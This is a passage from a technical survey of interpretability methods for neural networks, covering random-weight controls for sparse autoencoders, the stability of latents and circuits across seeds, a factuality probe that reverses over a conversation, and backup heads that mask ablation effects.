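In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits Bricken and colleagues' 2023 finding that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

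In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the smallest Pythia model and on a copy with random weights except for its trained embeddings. The SAEs reconstructed both networks' activations about equally well, explaining on average 75% of the variance in the trained network and 71% in the random one. After pairing latents that were active on the same words, the team found almost no similarity between the geometry of the two dictionaries. But two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same trained network reached a similarity of only 0.376 at matching layers, so part of the mismatch probably comes from the SAEs.

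Heap and colleagues propose two reasons why random networks do so well. One is that the input is already sparse. Suppose a word's embedding is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. If a random layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

Only the dictionary changes and the coefficients $z$ stay the same, so an SAE can still find a sparse description. Real layers are not purely linear, but in a toy example the pattern also held for a small nonlinear network.

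The other possible reason is that random networks add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors, and Gaussian noise with matching mean and variance, through a small random network. In both cases, an SAE could represent the output more sparsely than the input. They don't know which of the two effects matters more in the transformers.

### The difference that the scores missed

Most latents from the randomised networks were simple. One was active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis clubs, medical training equipment and running shoes. Another was active on "Stark", whether the text mentioned Tony Stark or a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions. Such latents score well because the score depends only on how easy a latent is to describe.

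To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. If $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on word $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

which is zero for a latent that responds to one word only. In the trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it tended to stay lower.

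High entropy alone is poor evidence that a latent represents an abstract concept, since latents in the noise control also had high entropy. It is more convincing that some latents in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model were active on many different words and still matched their descriptions. In the model's random versions, latents active on a wider range of words generally matched their descriptions less well.

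The description score may also miss large differences between SAEs. On a one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active latents reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard ones but had similar description scores. Similar scores for trained and random networks are therefore a good reason not to cite a high average score as evidence of learning. They are weak evidence about any particular latent, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing beyond what random networks contain.

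### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A researcher can also test how much the SAE's own training contributes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but left part of the SAE random. With a frozen decoder, the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values. With a frozen encoder, random directions determine which inputs activate each latent, and the SAE learns only the activation threshold and the decoder. With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction.

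The table gives the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, and guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, the researcher might swap in latents from "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

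| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Description scores were also close, at 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current measures cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

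Saying that the baselines match the trained SAE is too strong. The headline figures compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each measure, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing, but neither baseline does well on both. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons don't establish equality.

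Two of the baselines can also learn more than their names suggest. Probing accuracy and description scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn everything these measures depend on. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline here, and its margin over guessing is about 60% of the trained SAE's.

The soft-frozen decoder can learn useful directions too. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a cosine of up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with any target at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature, but a cosine of 0.6 may be enough for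 editing.

At layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE scored 0.512 for editing and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would change none of the targeted facts and preserve all the others. The near-tie probably means none of the SAEs could edit much.

### Seasons in a weather model, concepts in a language model

A random network can reproduce one part of a result and not another. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained SAEs on GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network from Google DeepMind. The latents' activity had clear peaks at daily, half-daily, yearly and half-yearly intervals. Some latents seemed to follow particular phenomena, such as tropical cyclones or the extent of Arctic sea ice.

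An SAE trained on a GraphCast with random weights also had latents with daily and seasonal peaks. These peaks reflect the seasons in the weather data, so they can appear in the activations without any learning. But the most active latents from the trained network appeared much more closely related to weather phenomena, while those from the random network mainly marked particular regions of the globe.

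MacMillan and Ouellette made this comparison by eye. The comparison matters most for the sea-ice latent, which is striking because GraphCast receives no data on ice. Random networks also produce seasonal latents, and a latent that only followed the seasons in the far north would track the ice fairly well. The evidence for the cyclone latent is stronger. Used alone to detect cyclones, it reached an F1 score of 0.48, against 0.01 for the best single neuron (F1 combines missed cyclones and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Raising or lowering its activity made a forecast hurricane stronger or weaker. Fitting the same detector to the random network's latents would show how much of the 0.48 came from training.

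The control separates trained from random networks more sharply in Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*. They don't train an SAE at all. They take each number in a language model's activations and keep only whether it is positive or negative. For a concept such as animals, they collect up to 50 example words and check how well the sign of each activation separates these words from the rest of the vocabulary. If $p^+$ is the share of example words with a positive sign and $p^-$ the share among all other words, the score is

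$$\frac{1 + |p^+ - p^-|}{2},$$

so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Each concept gets the score of its best activation.

| Model | Average score, random weights | Average score, trained | Concepts above 0.75, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

In the main analysis of the trained models, all or nearly all the concepts scored above 0.75. Average scores are somewhat higher in that analysis (0.854 to 0.877), but the gap is large either way.

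The random scores exceed 0.5 because the best of several thousand activations will separate almost any 50 words a little by luck. When Nalagatla and colleagues tried random sets of words, 95% of the sets scored below about 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the model. The random versions of Qwen and Gemma therefore score no better than luck, and Mistral's scores slightly better. The researchers tried only one random version of each model.

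This result depends on randomising the embeddings. The same method detected all 175 concepts in Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma from the trained embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them. If the random networks had kept the trained embeddings, at least their early layers would probably have passed.

What the comparison can show also depends on what the score requires. "Horse" and "rabbit" have to share a sign because of what they mean, and a fully random network has no information about meaning. The description scores for SAEs don't require such information, since a latent for the single word "Stark" can score very well.

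### True claims that the control rejects

Structure in an untrained network can come from the data (like the seasons in GraphCast), the architecture or the embeddings. MacMillan and Ouellette found latents in the trained GraphCast that follow the grid the model uses to divide up the globe, which is an example of structure from the architecture.

A trained network can still use structure that was present before training. Heap and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment in which Zhong and Andreas trained only a transformer's embeddings and left all its other weights random. The network still learned to carry out algorithms. Most of its weights never changed, so a researcher who rejected everything already present in the random network would reject part of the mechanism.

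The comparison with an untrained network is therefore relevant to the claim that a network has *learned* a structure. If the claim is only that the network *uses* the structure, its origin doesn't matter, and a causal test on the trained network is more informative. Running the same causal test on the random network is often pointless. For example, researchers often replace activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text, but a random network already predicts text very badly, so this measurement tells them little.

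The control can also check whether a method is able to fail. Flexible nonlinear maps succeed on random networks because they can fit almost anything. A high score on a random network could therefore mean that the method is too flexible, or that the network really contains the structure. Heap and colleagues' noise control helps distinguish these explanations. Their method scored near chance when words had no consistent representation, so it does not find describable latents everywhere. On random networks it seems to have found something real but simple, the identity of individual words.

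### The dispute over saliency maps

A similar argument arose some years earlier in image recognition. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised a trained network's layers one after another, starting from the output, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that such maps can't explain what a network has learned. Maps based on plain gradients did change, so they passed the test.

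Yona and Greenfeld replied in 2021 that some of the failures could be due to the image tasks in the experiments rather than the methods. In 2023, Binder and colleagues pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Parts of the lower layers with large activations are likely to contribute strongly to the output whatever random weights lie above them. An accurate map of the randomised network should therefore still partly resemble the original map, but the test penalises a method for that resemblance.

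They also showed that the test can give excellent scores to bad methods, because maps that carry no information can still change a great deal when the network changes. The test's ranking of methods also disagreed with rankings based on whether the network's output depended on the highlighted pixels. Failing the randomisation test was therefore weaker evidence against a method than many people had assumed, though these results don't show that guided backpropagation is reliable.

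The objection about intact lower layers doesn't apply directly to Heap and colleagues' fully randomised models, which have no trained layers. But researchers still need to work out how similar the correct results for two networks would be before they count similar results as a failure. If both networks read the same English text, the correct results would probably be fairly similar, at least for latents that respond to single words.

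### Three pass rules

Researchers can turn the comparison into a pass-or-fail test in at least three ways. They can require the structure to be absent before training, to be stronger after training, or only to have been changed by training in some specified way. These rules can give different results on the same evidence.

| Result | Absent before training | Stronger after training | Changed by training |
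|---|---|---|---|
| Description scores of SAE latents, largest Pythia model | Fail | Fail | Pass: activation spreads over more words in later layers |
| Daily and seasonal peaks in GraphCast | Fail | Unclear | Tentative pass: latents seem closer to weather phenomena |
| Part of speech in LSTMs, probes with all the labels | Fail: 94% before training | Pass: 96 to 97% after | Pass: neighbouring words became harder to read out |
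| Word concepts in the signs of Qwen and Gemma | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Requiring that a structure be absent from the untrained network suits only the claim that training created the structure from nothing. For other claims, this rule produces many false negatives. If half the true claims in a batch concern structure that the network inherited from its data or architecture, and the rule rejects all of them, its sensitivity cannot exceed 0.5. The same limit applies to any joint requirement that includes the rule. The result can also depend on how much data is used to train the probe. With only 1% of the labelled sentences, Zhang and Bowman would have counted part of speech as absent from their untrained LSTMs.

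A rule that a structure must be stronger in the trained network than in an untrained one suits the claim that the network has learned something. Méloux and colleagues apply such a rule when they compare a trained network with 20 random copies. The rule rejects structure that the network had before training and uses without strengthening, and it has little power when the untrained score is already close to the maximum. It can also accept a false claim if the two networks differ in the size of their weights. Heap and colleagues found that their re-randomised models, which keep the mean and variance of the trained weights, resembled the trained models more than the step-0 models did. A researcher who compared a trained model only with step 0 might therefore mistake an effect of weight size for learning.

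Accepting a claim whenever any measure differs between the trained and untrained networks rejects the fewest true claims, but this rule is far too easy to satisfy. Training alters nearly every weight, so with enough data some measure will always differ. The rule is useful only if the researcher states beforehand what change to expect and why it matters. For an SAE latent that supposedly represents economic development, the researcher might predict that the latent responds to many different words on that subject, and that no latent from a random network with weights of the same size does so equally well.

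## Whether real structure must reappear across seeds and contexts

A latent that no random network can match may still fail to appear when the researcher retrains the SAE. How much this counts against a claim depends on what changed between the two runs.

| What changes | What stays the same | Claim that a failure counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The network's seed | Architecture and training data | Networks trained this way usually learn the structure |
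| The SAE's seed | The network and its activations | The latent is a unit of the network, and not just one of several ways to describe it |
| The data sample | The network and the kind of input | The result holds for inputs of this kind |
| The context | The network and the direction under test | The direction means the same thing everywhere |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, for instance, varied only the data sample, which leaves open whether a retrained SAE would contain latent 17,491.

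A structure's failure to reappear is fairly easy to interpret when the network's seed changes, and harder when the network stays the same. Quirke's tiny network formed a compact state in only one of three seeds. That result counts against the claim that this kind of training reliably produces a compact state, but not against the finding about the network that formed one.

### Matching latents by angle

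The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run need not correspond to latent 12 in another. Researchers therefore pair latents across runs by the cosine similarity of their dictionary directions, which is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees.

Random directions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7, but two directions that do can still differ a good deal. Projecting one direction onto the other captures only about half of the first direction's squared length.

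Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs trained with different seeds one-to-one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by decoder vector (the direction it adds) and by encoder vector (which determines when it is active) gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only 30% of latents were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M, even though both Pythia runs saw the same data in the same order. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

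Many of the unshared latents had convincing descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other run (cosine 0.10) seemed to respond to fragments of longer words. Description scores are weak evidence that a latent matters, as the random transformers showed. Still, a researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the network separates out these citations.

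A much smaller dictionary gave almost the opposite result. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted a short list of the steps that language models take when they reason in writing. They averaged a model's activations over each sentence and trained an SAE with only 15 latents on these averages. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) matched, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.886.

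Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to dictionary size, and Paulo and Belrose also found more sharing in smaller dictionaries. An SAE with 15 latents has to use them for the largest patterns in the data, while one with 131,000 can also include many refinements that could have been learned differently. The high rate is therefore good evidence that the sentences have a few dominant patterns, but not that the model uses those directions. Because SAEs are trained to find directions that explain variance, Venhoff and colleagues fitted separate vectors when they wanted to change a model's behavior.

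### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

An unshared latent could be an accident, or it could be one of several equally good descriptions of something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to tell these apart by training 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, and only the starting weights differed. For a latent with direction $e_i$, they calculated the share of the other $N = 95$ runs that contained a match:

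$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j \cos\bigl(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\bigr) \ge 0.7\Bigr\}.$$

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. They say relatively few latents fall in between, but by these figures 38% do.

Whether a latent passes can therefore depend on how many runs the researcher requires. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, so roughly three-quarters of the latents would pass a test based on a single retraining, while about half pass the 95% rule.

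Unstable latents were active less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of words or word fragments compared with 0.44%. They also tended to respond to more superficial patterns in the text. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents used the word "substring" 38.9% of the time, against 11.3% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many to allow for the difference in activity. Discarding them would therefore matter little to someone who wants to account for most of GPT-2's average performance, but a latent can matter a great deal on a few rare inputs while barely changing the average. Longer training didn't eliminate unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion words and word fragments.

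Gerasimov and colleagues found much more agreement between runs when they looked at the unstable latents as a group. The group's directions are concentrated in a subspace. Their effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they use) is 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80 to 81% for stable latents. The subspace from one run also accurately described the unstable latents of another run.

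Some of that agreement is unavoidable, because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the squared length of almost any set of directions. A simple classifier provides better evidence that the region is distinctive. After learning to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run, it did almost as well on another run, with an F1 score of about 0.73 for latents that never reappeared. Labelling every latent unstable would have scored below 0.2.

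The likely explanation is that the runs represent the same space with different axes. On a map, one person can give positions as distances north and east, and another as distances northeast and southeast. Both descriptions are exact, but comparing their axes one by one would suggest that they disagree.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could happen using a toy dataset of 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features point in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lie in one plane. Each artificial activation is the sum of eight features. SAEs trained on these data recovered the 80 unrelated features almost perfectly from every seed. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly. In further versions of the toy dataset, the subspace of these latents was more similar across seeds than chance would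 predict.

Different axes within the plane probably can't explain the whole result, at least with a threshold of 0.7. That threshold allows 46 degrees on either side, so four latents spread evenly around the plane would match any direction in it. A rate of 25% suggests that the SAEs had very few latents in the plane, or that those latents also mixed in directions from outside it. This objection doesn't apply to GPT-2, where the subspace has several hundred effective dimensions and two random directions in it would almost never match.

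In the toy dataset, a researcher who decides that an unstable latent is not a true feature is usually right, but concluding that the plane has no structure would be a false negative. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in GPT-2 arises this way. Their evidence that the subspace recurs concerns directions, and it would be stronger if removing the whole subspace found in one run affected the network in the same way as removing the one found in another.

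They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of thresholds, most of the stable latents disappeared, although automatic descriptions could still score well. Stability across SAE seeds distinguished the trained network from the random one, which description scores might not have done. The random network's latents may still have described something. If they mostly recorded single words, as in the random transformers that Heap and colleagues studied, each SAE may have learned different words from a vocabulary much larger than its dictionary.

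### Whether a match has the same effect

Two latents can pass the 0.7 threshold and still do different things. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for each patch. Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer and recorded the change in the network's output, $\delta$. Removing the latent's match from an SAE with another seed gave a second change, $\delta'$. The pair passed if

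$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over held-out images. The difference between the two effects could then be at most half the size of the original effect.

| Network and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs with the same effect, of 2,560 | Close matches | Close matches with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
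| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

A close match is a pair whose encoder and decoder cosines are both above 0.7. Every pair that passed was a close match, but 208 of the 512 close matches at layer 6 of DINOv2 failed.

The reason is partly geometric. Let $c$ be the cosine between the two dictionary directions, $\rho$ the similarity of the latents' activity across the images, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. At the edited layer, the relative difference between their contributions is

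$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Even with the most favourable $r$, this can't fall below $1 - (c\rho)^2$. With a cosine of 0.7 and identical activity, the difference is at least 0.51, about twice the limit of 0.25. Meeting the limit takes a $c\rho$ of about 0.87. Later layers can shrink or enlarge the difference, but 0.7 is evidently too loose a threshold for claiming that two latents do the same job. When Li fitted a rule to predict from the cosines which pairs would pass, the best threshold for the dictionary directions was 0.96.

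Identical directions aren't enough either. Li made copies of the SAEs that kept every dictionary direction but shuffled the encoder vectors, so each latent was active on the wrong inputs. None of the 640 pairs passed, even though every pair had a decoder cosine similarity of 1.

The controls make it unlikely that the pairs passed by chance. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when Li matched latents to an SAE with random frozen directions, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. The shares depend on the limit of 0.25, which is a convention. A limit of 0.5 would raise the lowest share from 12% to 16%, and a limit of 0.1 would lower it to about 8%.

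Li also tried to reproduce the effect of a latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. This worked for at most 11 of the poor matches in any setting, out of between 544 and 2,048. It might have worked for many more if the two runs had only chosen different axes for the same space. One possible reason is that two SAEs can cover the same directions but switch their latents on for different inputs, which no fixed weighting can undo. Li studied image networks and Gerasimov and colleagues mainly GPT-2, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that finding the same subspace twice is a weaker result than finding the same parts twice.

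### Stability that comes from the method

Runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the network. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, which tie the dictionary directions to typical points in the data so that runs agree more. Brzozowski and Chung, whose 2026 study Li cites, traced the stability of these SAEs to how researchers initialise them and measure stability. If they are right, the agreement reflects what the runs had in common before training, and researchers relying on a stability test would wrongly attribute it to the network.

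In an extreme case, two SAEs whose decoders stay frozen at the same random directions would match perfectly, though neither had learned any of those directions. A milder version of this seems to have happened with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. A 2024 study matched latents between the SAEs of adjacent layers and reported positive results. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, and they think the positive results probably depend on this.

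The choice of SAE also affects stability. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.3% of latents were unstable in SAEs with the older type of sparsity penalty, compared with 9.8% in SAEs that keep only the 64 most active latents. But at a similar level of sparsity, the older type explained less of the variance (83.3%, compared with 89.2% for the newer type). A researcher could therefore pass a stability test by choosing an SAE that describes the network less accurately.

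This trade-off isn't always necessary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it was nearly as accurate as a standard SAE. But its stability comes partly from this selection, so it isn't independent evidence that the latents are real.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

The same question is sharper for circuits, because researchers often speak of *the* circuit for a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the network and the task fixed and changed only the words in the prompts. Each prompt had five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model had to produce the target.

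The study tested five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with words from four frequency bands and a mixed control sample. An algorithm went through the connections between model components and removed those whose loss hardly changed the output. Using three fresh samples for each combination of model and word set produced 75 circuits.

Circuits for rarer words were larger in the four bigger models, but circuits from the same frequency band shared only slightly more connections than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Only 21 to 27% of the connections recurred in all three samples from one band. A researcher who compared one circuit for rare words with one for common words could easily have mistaken this noise between samples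 for two mechanisms.

To compare what the circuits did, Makou and colleagues then started from the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The accuracy gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97% of the gain on the condition the added connections came from. Circuits from one sample also worked almost as well on another sample from the same band.

Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the models above 70 million parameters. Connections found in all five recovered only 14 to 71%, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Requiring connections to appear in all five conditions would have discarded most of a working circuit, probably because the model has several usable routes and the algorithm doesn't always keep the same one.

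The result also depends on whether the claim concerns connections or components. When Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing connections of every component in the strict core, the core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. The heads that do the copying were also more stable than their connections. In the billion-parameter model, every head they classified as an induction head belonged to the core common to all conditions.

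As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained ten small networks on a task with two rules. Depending on the first word, the network had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules, and in six of them separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components. The same circuit analysis detected the difference in all six. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated circuits for the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

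That control shows that the analysis can detect two largely separate routes, but it could miss smaller differences. Makou and colleagues calculate that the smallest advantage for a circuit's own band that they had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They observed an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was statistically significant in all five models.

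They attribute this advantage to the ablation method, because it was no longer significant when they replaced activations with zeros or averages. This argument is not very strong. With zeros, the three largest models gained almost nothing from any added connections, so there was little to compare. With averages, the advantage in those models was larger, about 5 to 7 points, but too uncertain to be significant. There could still be a small degree of real specialisation, but the results rule out a separate copying mechanism for each band at anything like the scale of the two-rule networks. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement had similar results.

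The 75 circuits therefore count against calling any one of them the circuit for copying, much as the many valid circuits did in the tiny XOR networks. A given circuit can still be sufficient for most of the model's copying.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

So far the network has done the same task throughout, and most of the variation has come from the researcher's method, but a change of context can alter the network's activations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a direction for factuality in Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with either answer filled in and fitted a probe to tell true answers from false ones.

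If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin is

$$\sum_i \bigl[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\bigr],$$

where $a_i^{+}$ is the true answer and $a_i^{-}$ the false one. A positive margin means that the direction ranks true answers higher overall, and a negative one means that it ranks false answers higher.

With no earlier conversation, the probe cleanly separated true answers from false ones. When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of deliberately wrong answers, the margin between true and false answers became negative. The obvious explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

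Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to mark true answers in both. They then replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, an AI system discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation.

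The model's answers also changed over that conversation. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The chakra case is clearer than the case about a model's consciousness, where the true answer is open to dispute.

Other conversations help explain the reversal. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the side it was playing. Two science fiction stories had much less effect, even though one was about a language model with the same name becoming conscious. The direction seems to follow what the current speaker would assert. A lasting change in what the model knows would explain these results less well.

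The evidence covers only a few conversations and concepts. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Lampinen and colleagues also measured the direction after the answer was already in the prompt, so these measurements can't show whether the direction influences the model's answers. In separate experiments, they added directions before the model answered and found that the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

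### When a change refutes a claim

Lampinen and colleagues' results refute the claim that the direction marks truth in every context, since the margin did not always stay positive. The results are consistent with the narrower claim that the direction separates true from false answers to general questions, because it did so in both conversations.

In other cases it is less clear what a failed stability test refutes. If SAE training recovered a unique list of the network's features, every seed should yield the same list. The 30% figure for Llama is strong evidence that training doesn't recover such a list, but one might still exist. Paulo and Belrose point out that SAE training has many local optima (solutions that no small adjustment improves) and that different seeds can end in different ones. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about SAEs than about what Llama contains.

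Researchers can rescue almost any claim by narrowing it after it fails. They can say that a latent that disappears on retraining was only a description from one run, or restrict a probe that fails in a conversation to empty prompts. The narrower claim deserves more credit if it predicts something new. For example, if the factuality direction follows the current speaker, it should switch when the speaker switches and move less after an obvious fiction, and it did both. For unstable latents, the corresponding prediction is that whole subspaces from different seeds have interchangeable effects.

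A true but narrower claim may also be too narrow for its purpose. A developer might want to use the factuality direction to interrupt a chatbot when it starts telling users falsehoods. In the chakra conversation, the probe would have ranked the false answers as more factual, so the developer would need a probe that had passed tests on conversations of that kind, not only on general questions.

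## When ablation and patching miss real structure or invent it

Even a direction that keeps its meaning in every conversation can fail a causal test if the network also holds the same information elsewhere. Suppose two units, A and B, both equal 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular, and the network writes a plural verb if either unit is 1. When the subject is plural, ablating either unit alone changes nothing because the other is still 1, but ablating both stops the network from writing a plural verb. A researcher who tests one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters, and testing more sentences won't help, since the true effect of each single ablation is zero.

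Patching in the opposite direction would find both units. If the researcher starts from a singular sentence and copies in A's value from a plural one, the verb becomes plural. But this fails in a network that needs both units at once, where ablating either one removes the behaviour.

Suppose that 100 units each add 0.05 to the margin, the difference between the network's scores for the plural and the singular verb. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, an effect must reach about 0.2 to stand out from the noise, so the effect of ablating any one unit falls well short. Ablating all 100 together has an effect of 5, which is 25 times the threshold. More data would help in this case, although the researcher would need 16 times as many sentences to lower the threshold to 0.05, the effect of a single unit. Ablating ten of the units together would also exceed the original threshold. But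 if the 100 units lie among 1,000 others of the same kind, ten units picked at random will include about one of them, so the researcher needs some reason for choosing a particular group.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, describe a real case of this kind. They looked for information about which of the two names came first in the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction so that replacing the activation along it with the value from another prompt changes the answer in the intended way. A direction trained on any single attention head in layer 8 never switched the answer. A direction trained on two heads together switched fewer than 20% of answers, while one trained on the layer's whole attention output switched about 48%. The zeros are partly due to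 the score, which counts only switched answers, so a head that moved the odds halfway towards the other name would also score zero.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Redundancy can also appear only after an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, trace the evidence for such self-repair back to the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues ablated the "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and found that other heads, the backup name movers, took over much of their function. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model and called it the Hydra effect. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda attributed part of the effect to normalisation, which rescales the network's activations and so enlarges what remains after an ablation, and part to neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so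 less when it is ablated. They thought a single explanation unlikely.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a margin of 2.57 between the right name and the wrong one in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main name-mover heads lowered it only to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. That drop alone would suggest that the three heads account for only about a ninth of the margin.

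This can lead to a false negative for the name movers. A researcher who ablates a backup head in the otherwise intact model and sees little change is right that the model hardly depends on that head there, but still doesn't know whether it would take over if the name movers were removed.

### Ranking heads after removing the main ones

Gong and colleagues use a small example to show why measurements on the intact model can't reveal a perfectly dormant backup. Let $q$ be 1 while the main heads are present and 0 once they are removed. A backup $b$ and an irrelevant unit $n$ both have an activation of 1, and the output is $q + (1-q)b$.

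| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 |
| $n$ | 1 |
| Main heads | 1 |
| Main heads and $b$ | 0 |
| Main heads and $n$ | 1 |

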